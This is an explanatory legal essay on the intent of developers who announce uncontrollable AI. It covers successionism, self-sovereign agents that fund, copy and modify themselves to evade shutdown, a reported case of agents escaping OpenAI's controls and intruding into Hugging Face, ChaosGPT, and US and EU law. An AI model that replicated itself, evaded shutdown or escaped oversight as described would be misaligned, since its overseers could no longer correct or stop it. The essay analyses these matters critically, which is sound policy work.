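# Legal treatment of developers who publicly declare intent to build uncontrollable AI

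## Who says they want AI beyond human control, and what the law could do

A small number of AI researchers, entrepreneurs and programmers say publicly that they want AI that people cannot control, or that AI should one day replace humanity. Some only argue for this, while others publish code. Their statements matter legally because courts often treat the same act differently depending on the intent behind it.

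Uncontrollable AI is an AI system that its makers and the authorities cannot reliably monitor, correct, restrain or shut down. A developer who declares an intent to build AI beyond human oversight may be sincere, exaggerating to increase sales, or mistaken about what the software can do.

### The successionists

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done much to bring its supporters together. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". WIRED reported in June 2025 on a symposium he had held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He wrote in his invitation, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces from that report, that the event was about "posthuman transition" and not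 about AI that serves forever as a tool. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he interviews guests about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape US AI policy. Afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because the machines had been trained on human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so remarks like his are public but anonymous.

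Some guests hoped to merge humans with machines, and one biologist wanted AI to work out how to do it and then to "take it off the leash". Others looked forward to descendants that leave humanity behind altogether.

In a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price called people at the far end of this range "cheerful apocalyptics". The most eminent of them is Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton compared AI to a child and asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn a misbehaving child off. In the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he also says that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end "would be OK". He had been blunter with a reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that human consciousness "can go on without meat humans".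 But Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton neither runs a big technology firm nor designs its models. Sutton's statements also show that he accepts this outcome, not that he is working to bring it about.

It is hard to know how many people think this way. Samuel writes that the view is not fringe, but Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that it is fringe. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer at Microsoft, told Price that the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". This is only an informed impression, based on his conversations at conferences and dinners.

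### Self-sovereign agents

Other builders are less interested in a successor to humanity than in software that nobody owns. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) gives the clearest definition of this idea. A self-sovereign agent is an AI agent that pays for and continues its own operation without human involvement. It must work without real-time supervision, and earn and spend enough to keep itself running. It must also be able to move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and to change its own methods when conditions change.

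The paper describes four levels on the path to such an agent. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money, and can shut the agent down by revoking a password. At Level 2 the agent covers its own costs (E[R] ≥ C), where E[R] is its expected revenue over a period such as a week and C is what it spends in that period on running the AI model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still runs on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. At Level 3 it rents new machines and copies itself onto them, and the copies survive as a group as long as new ones start up faster than existing ones are shut down. By Level 4 the developer has, in the paper's phrase, launched and detached, and the agent can also modify itself to work around whatever countermeasures the platforms adopt.

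Developers don't have to give up all control. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: every copy keeps its own earnings, all copies draw on a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first. In the second arrangement, the developer could still cut off the agents' funds by emptying the wallet, and so keeps considerably more control than the word "sovereign" implies.

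No agent had reached Level 4 when they wrote. Their economic evidence included a 2025 benchmark on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since.

People are already announcing AI that needs no human operator, without waiting for Level 4. In February 2026 the programmer Sigil Wen presented Automaton, an open-source agent, as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. The project's page, Conway Research's *Automaton*, calls it a "self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" and adds "No human operator required." When first started, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts carrying out a seed instruction from its creator. As its balance falls, it switches to cheaper AI models and drops non-essential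 tasks, and at zero it stops. A successful copy rents a new machine, funds a "child's" wallet and starts the child running.

The same page describes several limits. The first of three fixed laws is never to harm a human, and it ranks above the agent's survival. The creator keeps the right to audit every change the agent makes to itself. The agents run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen was buying the servers. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time and had reached the limits on his personal credit cards. On the scale above, Automaton has some of the machinery of Levels 3 and 4 but shares the weakness of Level 2, since a single host can shut it down, and it was not clear that it could run without a sponsor. However, anyone may copy the code without keeping the laws or the host.

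Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an older experiment that went further in one narrow respect, giving an agent named TEE_HEE exclusive ownership of an account on X, formerly Twitter. Its makers did this by locking the login credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency address inside secure hardware, and they wrote of releasing the agent into "the digital wilderness". X could still suspend the account, and somebody has to keep the hardware running.

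Other announcements deserve even less trust, and a product declared unstoppable is quite often one that somebody could stop. Moltbunker advertises a network on which agents could copy themselves "without centralized gatekeepers". *Personality Self-Replicators* judges it likely to be a cryptocurrency scam, though it expects a working equivalent before long. In a June 2026 survey covered in Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, more than two dozen academics disputed the wider claim that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous.

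### Laboratories that want to keep control

The heads of the largest AI companies also talk about losing control of AI, but they describe it as a danger. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to build AI afterward.

Their companies say they want to be able to shut their AI down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This is hard to build because a powerful model runs across many machines and can't be stopped by unplugging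 one of them.

The essay *On the Loose* describes the agents in the same incident as rogue but not sovereign. They were rogue because they did what nobody had authorised. They were not sovereign because they did not copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or look for replacement computers, and somebody could have cut the power as a last resort. OpenAI lost control temporarily and unintentionally, whereas Wen advertised the absence of a human operator as the point of the product.

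### Why anyone would want this

The moral case for succession starts from consciousness. If moral worth depends on the capacity for experience, and that capacity can exist in silicon as well as in flesh, then preferring humans as such looks like prejudice. Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" on these grounds in 2015. Faggella adds that an AI might carry consciousness much further through the universe than people could, and reach forms of value that humans cannot imagine. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, an essay critical of the idea, defends a version of successionism that does not maximise any single measure of value.

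Samuel replies that value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. The argument also has a gap, because nobody has shown that present AI systems are conscious, and even if they were, humans would not necessarily have to give way to them. A person can grant AI systems moral standing and still want an off switch, much as the law gives people rights and still permits their arrest.

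Others want AI beyond human control because they distrust central power. Hillier's *Sovereign AI* sets out a blueprint for a decentralised intelligence that would serve economic freedom "beyond centralized control", and Hillier has placed it in the public domain. Qu and colleagues describe a similar commercial worry, observing that platforms can suspend the accounts of agents that earn money or change their terms, so independence from any one platform protects the agents' income. A developer with this motive may bear humanity no ill will. But Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who is himself wary of central control, objected to Wen's project, warning that more autonomy without strong human alignment could raise the risk to everyone.

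Others think AI beyond human control is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and Mind Matters (2026), a critical outlet, published an account of his outlook in which people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Belief in inevitability is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds. *On the Loose* also predicts that truly sovereign agents will exist sooner or later, and a person can believe that while working to prepare for them.

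### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

An offence's mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind it requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes several grades. A person acts with purpose when they consciously aim to cause a result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

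Suppose a man burns down his own warehouse for the insurance money. His purpose is to destroy the building. If he knows a watchman is locked inside, he also knows the watchman will die, even though the death isn't part of his plan. If he has only heard that homeless people sometimes sleep there, and sets the fire without checking, he is reckless about killing them. If it never occurred to him that someone might be inside, but it should have, he is negligent, which is often enough for a civil claim but less often for a crime.

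The example also shows that one person can hold different states of mind about different results. An AI developer may have the purpose of making an agent that nobody can stop and still sincerely expect it to do good; Automaton's first law, for example, forbids harm. The developer's purpose is then to bring about the loss of control, but the same developer might be reckless, negligent or neither about any deaths or losses that follow. Only a statement that welcomes the harm itself comes close to showing a purpose to cause harm, and how much it would prove is a question of evidence.

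### Four things the law could do

The state could bring criminal charges. A prosecutor would have to prove the offence, including its mental element, beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction could lead to a fine or prison. When a reporter for Jacobin told Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, about Page's and Sutton's hopes, he said, "I personally think this should be criminalized." When the reporter asked exactly what he wanted outlawed, Bengio spoke of efforts to build such AI, which is a narrower target than the opinion itself.

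A court could instead order the developer to pay damages to the people the system has injured. The standard of proof is lower, but somebody must usually have suffered harm first. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can come earlier, and a developer who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. An agency could act earliest of all, by refusing a licence because of what the applicant says the work is for. It can do this only where the work needs a licence, and a person who never applies may be hard to reach.

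### Four imagined developers

The four developers below are hypothetical, but each resembles someone discussed above. They differ in what they say, what they build and how much they have to lose.

The advocate gives talks and publishes essays arguing that AI should succeed humanity. She doesn't write code, employ engineers or pay anyone else to build anything.

The laboratory founder has raised several hundred million dollars. He announces that his company's next AI system will have no off switch, because he thinks it is wrong for people to be able to shut it down. His engineers have begun work on it but released nothing.

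The lone developer has a little cryptocurrency and some rented servers. He releases an agent designed to earn money and copy itself to new machines, gives up his access to it, and declares that nobody can now stop it, though he may be wrong.

The warning executive runs a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI systems. She says in interviews that such systems may escape human control, and she spends heavily on preventing this while continuing to build them. Unlike the founder, she has never said she wants control to fail.

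## What a public statement proves about intent

A laboratory founder who intends to build uncontrollable AI and an executive warning of the danger could both tell a reporter that their next AI may escape human control. Before a court can use either remark as evidence of intent, it has to determine whether the speaker was describing a plan or a fear.

### Five things a speaker may mean

Richard Sutton expressed a moral belief when he said that humanity's end "would be OK" if people were holding the universe back. He ranked one outcome against another, as the imagined advocate does in the essays.

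People often forecast things they dread. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a post covered in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

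Elon Musk went a little further in July 2025, after his company released Grok-4. He thought AI would most likely turn out well, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, and said "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He was accepting a risk and didn't say he wanted the bad outcome, but a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would find the remark more useful than Hubinger's.

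A founder who says, "We are building our next model so that nobody, including us, can turn it off," is declaring a plan to remove human control. He would be declaring a plan to cause harm if he said, "We are building it to kill people."

Only the two plans state an intent. One test is whether the speaker would have failed if the result never came about. If humanity survives, Sutton will not have failed at anything, and Hubinger would be relieved. The founder, however, would have failed at what he set out to do if his model had a working off switch.

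### Between losing control and causing harm

The founder's statement is good evidence that he intends to build a model nobody can control, but not that he intends to harm anyone. He would get everything he wanted even if the model ran for a century, nobody could stop it, and it spent the whole time curing diseases.

A developer who declares an intent to build uncontrollable AI is comparable to a man who takes the brakes off a truck and lets it roll down a hill to see how far it goes. The man intends that nobody can stop the truck. Whether he intends to hurt anyone depends on what is at the bottom of the hill and what he knows about it. A crowded market would make a very different case from an empty field, even though his purpose is the same.

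Unless a statute makes the loss of control itself an offence, a prosecutor who has to prove intent to injure must connect the developer's stated intent to build uncontrollable AI with an intent to injure. Criminal law has a couple of doctrines that might provide that connection.

### Harm that is virtually certain

English courts treat a person as intending some results that he doesn't want. The leading case is *R v. Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the boy died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and the jury convicted him of murder.

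The Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn wrote that the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". If a defendant did not aim to cause serious harm, the jury may find intent only if he foresaw that harm as virtually certain. English judges had used lower thresholds before. In *Hyam* (1974), the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who killed a rival's children by setting fire to their house. The judge had told the jury that it was enough if she knew death or serious injury was "highly probable". Steyn thought the case had left the law "in a state of disarray".

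Steyn also discussed a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist might escape a murder conviction because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Steyn accepted this because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence. The example is probably closer to the release of an AI agent than the facts of Woollin are, because the harm depends on what other people do after the defendant has finished acting.

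Under this test, a lone developer who thinks his AI agent has a one-in-three chance of injuring somebody does not intend the injury, though he may well be reckless. American lawyers following the Model Penal Code would call foresight of a practically certain result "knowledge" rather than intent, but the threshold is about the same.

The certainty test for intent concerns the consequences of the defendant's own act, so successionists who call the replacement of humanity inevitable usually don't meet it, though they may seem to. A developer who says "AI will displace us sooner or later, whoever builds it" is expressing a view about history. Saying "This system will kill people once I switch it on" would be enough to meet the test if the developer meant it and then switched the system on.

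The *Woollin* test is harder to apply at scale. A firm that builds a hundred bridges can be practically certain, from accident statistics, that some worker will get hurt, yet nobody would say it intends the injury. A developer who releases an agent that makes ten thousand copies of itself might be just as sure that one of them will harm somebody. The firm can point to safety rules and to useful bridges. The developer's answer would be weaker, especially if he had discarded the means of stopping the copies, but his foresight would still be statistical, which fits the test awkwardly.

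A defendant who aims to cause harm intends it, even if he thinks he will probably fail. Guidance for criminal law students from Oxford University Press discusses a man who acts in order to kill a woman but thinks his plan is unlikely to work. He still intends her death, and the virtual certainty test does not apply.

### Harm only if somebody interferes

Conditional intent may close the gap in a narrower set of cases. Francois Holloway and an armed accomplice followed drivers until they parked, then demanded their keys at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that they had planned to hurt nobody, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The federal carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that a plan to shoot if necessary was enough, because a robber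 cannot cancel his intent by giving the victim a chance to obey a demand he has no right to make.

The reasoning in *Holloway* could also apply to a developer. Suppose the founder designs his system to injure technicians who try to disconnect it, and says so. Even if he sincerely hopes that nobody tries, he intends injury under that reasoning, because he has decided that it will happen if someone does. Most designs for unstoppable agents are less aggressive. If an agent responds to a shutdown attempt by copying itself to another server, it evades the technicians without hurting them, so conditional intent adds nothing to the case against its maker.

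Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the offence is meant to prevent. If a founder says, "We'll take out the off switch once we have proved the system can't hurt anyone," his condition rules out injury. Even if he is foolish to think he can prove that, he has not declared an intent to injure.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Holloway*, argued that in ordinary English people don't intend things they hope will not happen. Someone with a seriously ill friend, for example, doesn't say "I intend to go to his funeral next week". He also argued that, under the majority's reading, a man who buys cocaine for himself and tells his wife he could resell it in an emergency would be guilty of possessing it with intent to distribute. The majority relied partly on what Congress wanted from the carjacking law, so a prosecutor can't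 assume that every statute containing the word "intent" works the same way.

### Getting the words into evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But under Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it against them. Prosecutors can therefore play a founder's podcast remarks to a jury even if he never testifies, subject to constitutional limits on using speech as evidence.

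He can't use the same rule to play the jury a different episode in which he promised to be careful, because a party cannot use it to offer his own words, according to notes on evidence from Indiana University. He could try Rule 803(3), which admits statements of the speaker's state of mind at the time, including a motive, intent or plan.

When the defendant is a company, the rule covers statements by people the company authorised to speak on the subject, statements it adopted as its own, and statements its employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. A chief executive's product announcement will almost always qualify.

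Hubinger's post is a better test of the employee rule. He wrote "I personally think", which sounds like an attempt to separate his view from his employer's. But the rule doesn't require the company to have approved the message, and a safety researcher writing about AI safety is probably acting within the scope of his job. An Anthropic accountant who posted the same sentence probably would not be. The post can't establish the scope of Hubinger's job by itself, so the other side would also need other evidence, such as a job description.

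Timing matters too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 lawsuit against the leading AI companies, quotes a blog post about the dangers of AI that Sam Altman wrote in February 2015. OpenAI did not exist until that December, so under the federal rule this would not count as a statement by its employee. (The suit is in a California court, which applies the state's own evidence code.)

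Remarks that an engineer makes after leaving a company also fall outside the employee rule, but they have recently become easier to use. An amendment from the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), in force from 1 December, lets the jury treat an engineer's earlier statement as proof of what it asserts if he contradicts it when he testifies. Before the amendment, the jury could do this only if he had made the statement under oath.

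An employee's statement, even if a jury hears it, doesn't by itself prove that the company shared the employee's state of mind. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that companies have no minds, so courts attribute intent to them, partly by adding together what their people know. Hubinger's forecast could help show what Anthropic knew about the risk, but it would not be evidence that Anthropic planned to lose control of anything.

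### Jokes, performances and sales talk

How much it helps a defendant to claim that a statement was a joke depends on the area of law. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case about a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer, regardless of what he privately meant.

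In a prosecution that turns on intent, it matters whether the speaker meant what they said. The majority in *Holloway* noted that an empty threat or a bluff does not by itself amount to an intent to harm. English law was once closer to the contract approach. In 1960 the Lords held that a man who had killed a policeman was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, but Parliament reversed that in 1967. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to bring back objective standards for harm done by AI systems, for instance by presuming that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Under that presumption, a joke would be a much weaker defence. But their examples are defamation and copyright, which are very different from murder.

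Jurors cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from conduct and context. If a founder says he was joking when he talked about a missing off switch, but his engineers have spent eight months removing the shutdown code, the jury will probably not believe him.

ChaosGPT, from spring 2023, is an example of a declared destructive aim that may have been a performance. Its anonymous maker took Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model set its own next steps, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity, world domination and immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes how the agent searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Soviet Tsar bomb. The agent then generated a plan to gain the power it would need to obtain one by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law.

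Taken literally, the maker's instruction is a plan to cause harm, the most incriminating of the five kinds of statement. But almost everything around it suggests that the maker was putting on a show. The maker ran the experiment on YouTube, and Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) traces it to a YouTuber wondering whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was far from capable of that. This makes it less likely that the maker wanted to kill people, though it would not excuse someone who did.

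A prosecutor would also have trouble using the agent's rhyme about "Destroying humans, night and day" as a confession. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is something that a *person* asserts, and a program wrote the rhyme. The agent's maker might have adopted it by publishing it, but people often publish things they don't believe. Someone who repeated the stunt with a 2026 agent could be in much more legal trouble even if they were just as insincere, because a person who knows the agent might succeed can be reckless without intending harm.

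Sales talk is harder to interpret because it can be both sincere and self-interested, so a commercial motive doesn't prove that a speaker was bluffing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post, weeks before the company's stock market listing, as either a gaffe or calculated fear marketing. Fortune (2026) called an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as much a marketing message as an "impassioned prophecy", but added that this did not make him insincere.

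A founder who told investors he would build uncontrollable AI, and now says it was only hype, may invite an accusation of fraud if he said it to raise money. In fraud cases, American courts often disregard vague boasting, which they call puffery, because no sensible investor relies on it. "The freest mind ever built" is puffery, but "The model we ship in March will have no shutdown mechanism" is a specific claim that somebody can check, so a court is less likely to disregard it.

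### Dario Amodei's 25 percent

At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI goes catastrophically wrong, in particular by destroying humanity. Amodei said "I really hate that term", then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

In his answer, he admits that he knows of a serious risk. If a disaster followed and Anthropic argued that nobody could have foreseen it, opposing lawyers would use the clip to dispute that.

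It is much less clear what outcome Dario Amodei's 25% refers to. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a "society-ending disaster", while Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* put job losses and security risks in its headline. "Doom" can also include terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, which is not a loss of control. He was talking about the future of AI in general, so some of the 25% presumably belongs to other companies' systems. He was more specific in June 2026, when he gave a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse, according to the published summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

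Neither figure is close to a declaration of intent. He was forecasting, and 25% is far below virtual certainty. It fits the "substantial risk" that the House of Lords said in *Woollin* was not enough for intent.

Recklessness is the more serious possibility, but it requires more than knowing about a risk, and Amodei says he is working to reduce this one. He told Fortune (2023) that the chance of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%" and spoke in the same sentence of a duty to act on it. When VandeHei asked about creating a monster, Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark said "We worry a lot about that" and pointed to Anthropic's research into how its models think.

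Amodei also argues that Anthropic lowers the probability of collapse more than it raises it. If the chance would be 27% without the company and is 25% with it, then the 25% figure, which sounds like a confession, describes a world that Anthropic has made slightly safer. A jury could reject this argument as self-serving, and might decide that another well-funded competitor speeds up the race whatever its founders believe. But the case would depend on whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk overall, which the 25% figure doesn't show.

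If lawyers played only the first half of his answer, Rule 106 would also let the other side require the rest where fairness calls for it, and the jury would then hear about the 75%. Lawyers for the executive who gave the warning would still probably advise her to stop giving numbers, and the public would then learn less about what the people building these systems expect.

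## Whether building uncontrollable AI is illegal today

A developer who announces that he will build uncontrollable AI commits no crime unless some law forbids the AI or something he intends it to do. Similarly, a baker who announces that he will open a shop across the road to ruin his rival commits no crime, despite his motive, because anyone may open a bakery.

None of the main AI statutes in force in December 2026 forbids building uncontrollable AI. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that deals with loss of control, but all three treat it mainly as a hazard for companies to assess and report. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, including one that would impose prison sentences.

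### The laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of the largest AI models. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU AI Act is much broader, and the column below covers only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
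| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Any size |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
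| Research | No general exemption | Exempts universities doing academic research | Exempts models made only for scientific research, and most work before release |

The thresholds refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations and about 29 days to reach the European threshold.

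Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The developer must also consider models it uses only internally, and the chance that one of them gets around its oversight.

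If a developer loses control of such a model and somebody is injured or dies, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent. But SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A company that describes its precautions accurately and follows them has largely complied, even if they are weak.

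This law would barely affect the laboratory founder. He has raised several hundred million dollars in investment, but his company has released nothing and probably earns very little revenue. If his model passes the computing threshold, he must publish some basic information when he releases it and report serious incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a large company falsely claimed that its model had no off switch, California's attorney general could argue that the claim was a misleading statement about risk. The provision wouldn't apply if the claim were true.

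Both states have considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they began training a very large model, to have a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The amended act is close to SB 53, though it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

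### Europe's rules on control

The EU AI Act has more force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A 2025 code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, explains how companies can meet these duties. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

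The code is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act some other way. The founder would have trouble doing so if he sold his model in Europe, because he has said publicly that he rejects the most obvious precaution. His declaration could then matter a good deal as evidence that he hasn't reduced a risk, though not as an offence in itself.

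A developer might avoid the Act's requirements by not releasing anything. The Act excludes most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and it does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the threshold, but this duty, too, matters mainly to companies that intend to sell in Europe.

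The Act comes closest to requiring an off switch in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them and, where appropriate, halt them with a stop button or similar means. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules until at least December 2027. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so an agent that trades cryptocurrency to pay for its own servers would probably not count.

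The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Uncontrollable AI is not on that list.

These laws' drafters mostly imagined loss of control as an accident, and they don't seem to have considered a developer who would choose it. The introductory part of the EU Act refers to "unintended issues of control", and SB 53 refers to a model "evading" its developer. If the founder gives up control on purpose, his lawyers could argue that the model hasn't evaded him. That argument might fail, since SB 53 also covers a model that evades its *user*, and the European code's definition applies however people lose control.

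Britain and China have not banned building uncontrollable AI either. UK lawmakers have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, with support from the campaign group ControlAI. One of the lawmakers, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called such an AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk of AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

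### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would count a system as superintelligent if it beats people at cognitive work in most domains or tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

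The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, started with a broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published in early September, included systems that only *match* people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example of disempowerment. The change from matching people to beating them matters a lot because the strongest public models in late 2026 already equal skilled professionals at many kinds of work, so the earlier wording might have outlawed products with hundreds of millions of users.

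Neither definition mentions whether the system can be turned off. The ban would cover a superintelligent system that its makers could reliably turn off, but not a fairly weak agent that nobody could stop because it had spread to thousands of rented machines. Sanders and Casar want to keep people in control of AI by limiting what it can do, on the theory that nobody could control a sufficiently capable system for long.

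The bill deals with control more directly in what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar presented the bill as banning systems that display them. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. A ban on every system with a precursor characteristic would cover far more than superintelligence, because language models can already deceive people, and the Automaton agents that Sigil Wen announced in February rewrite parts of themselves.

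The sponsors have also been inconsistent about shutdown. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. But in the accompanying summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a company could keep the model once they were removed. The founder could also object that his model doesn't subvert shutdown commands, since he never gave it a way to receive them.

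For a founder who had announced that his model would have no off switch, the ban would probably matter less than the bill's other half, which would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, a company like his would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before any public release.

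### Twenty years in prison

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would force a company that broke either one to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The penalties would also apply to anyone who attempts to violate or get around the prohibitions. A declaration of intent would be most useful to a prosecutor in an attempt case, because an attempt depends on what the defendant was trying to do. Even if the founder never came close to building a superintelligence, his statement that he was trying to build one and his engineers' early work on it would provide much of the evidence.

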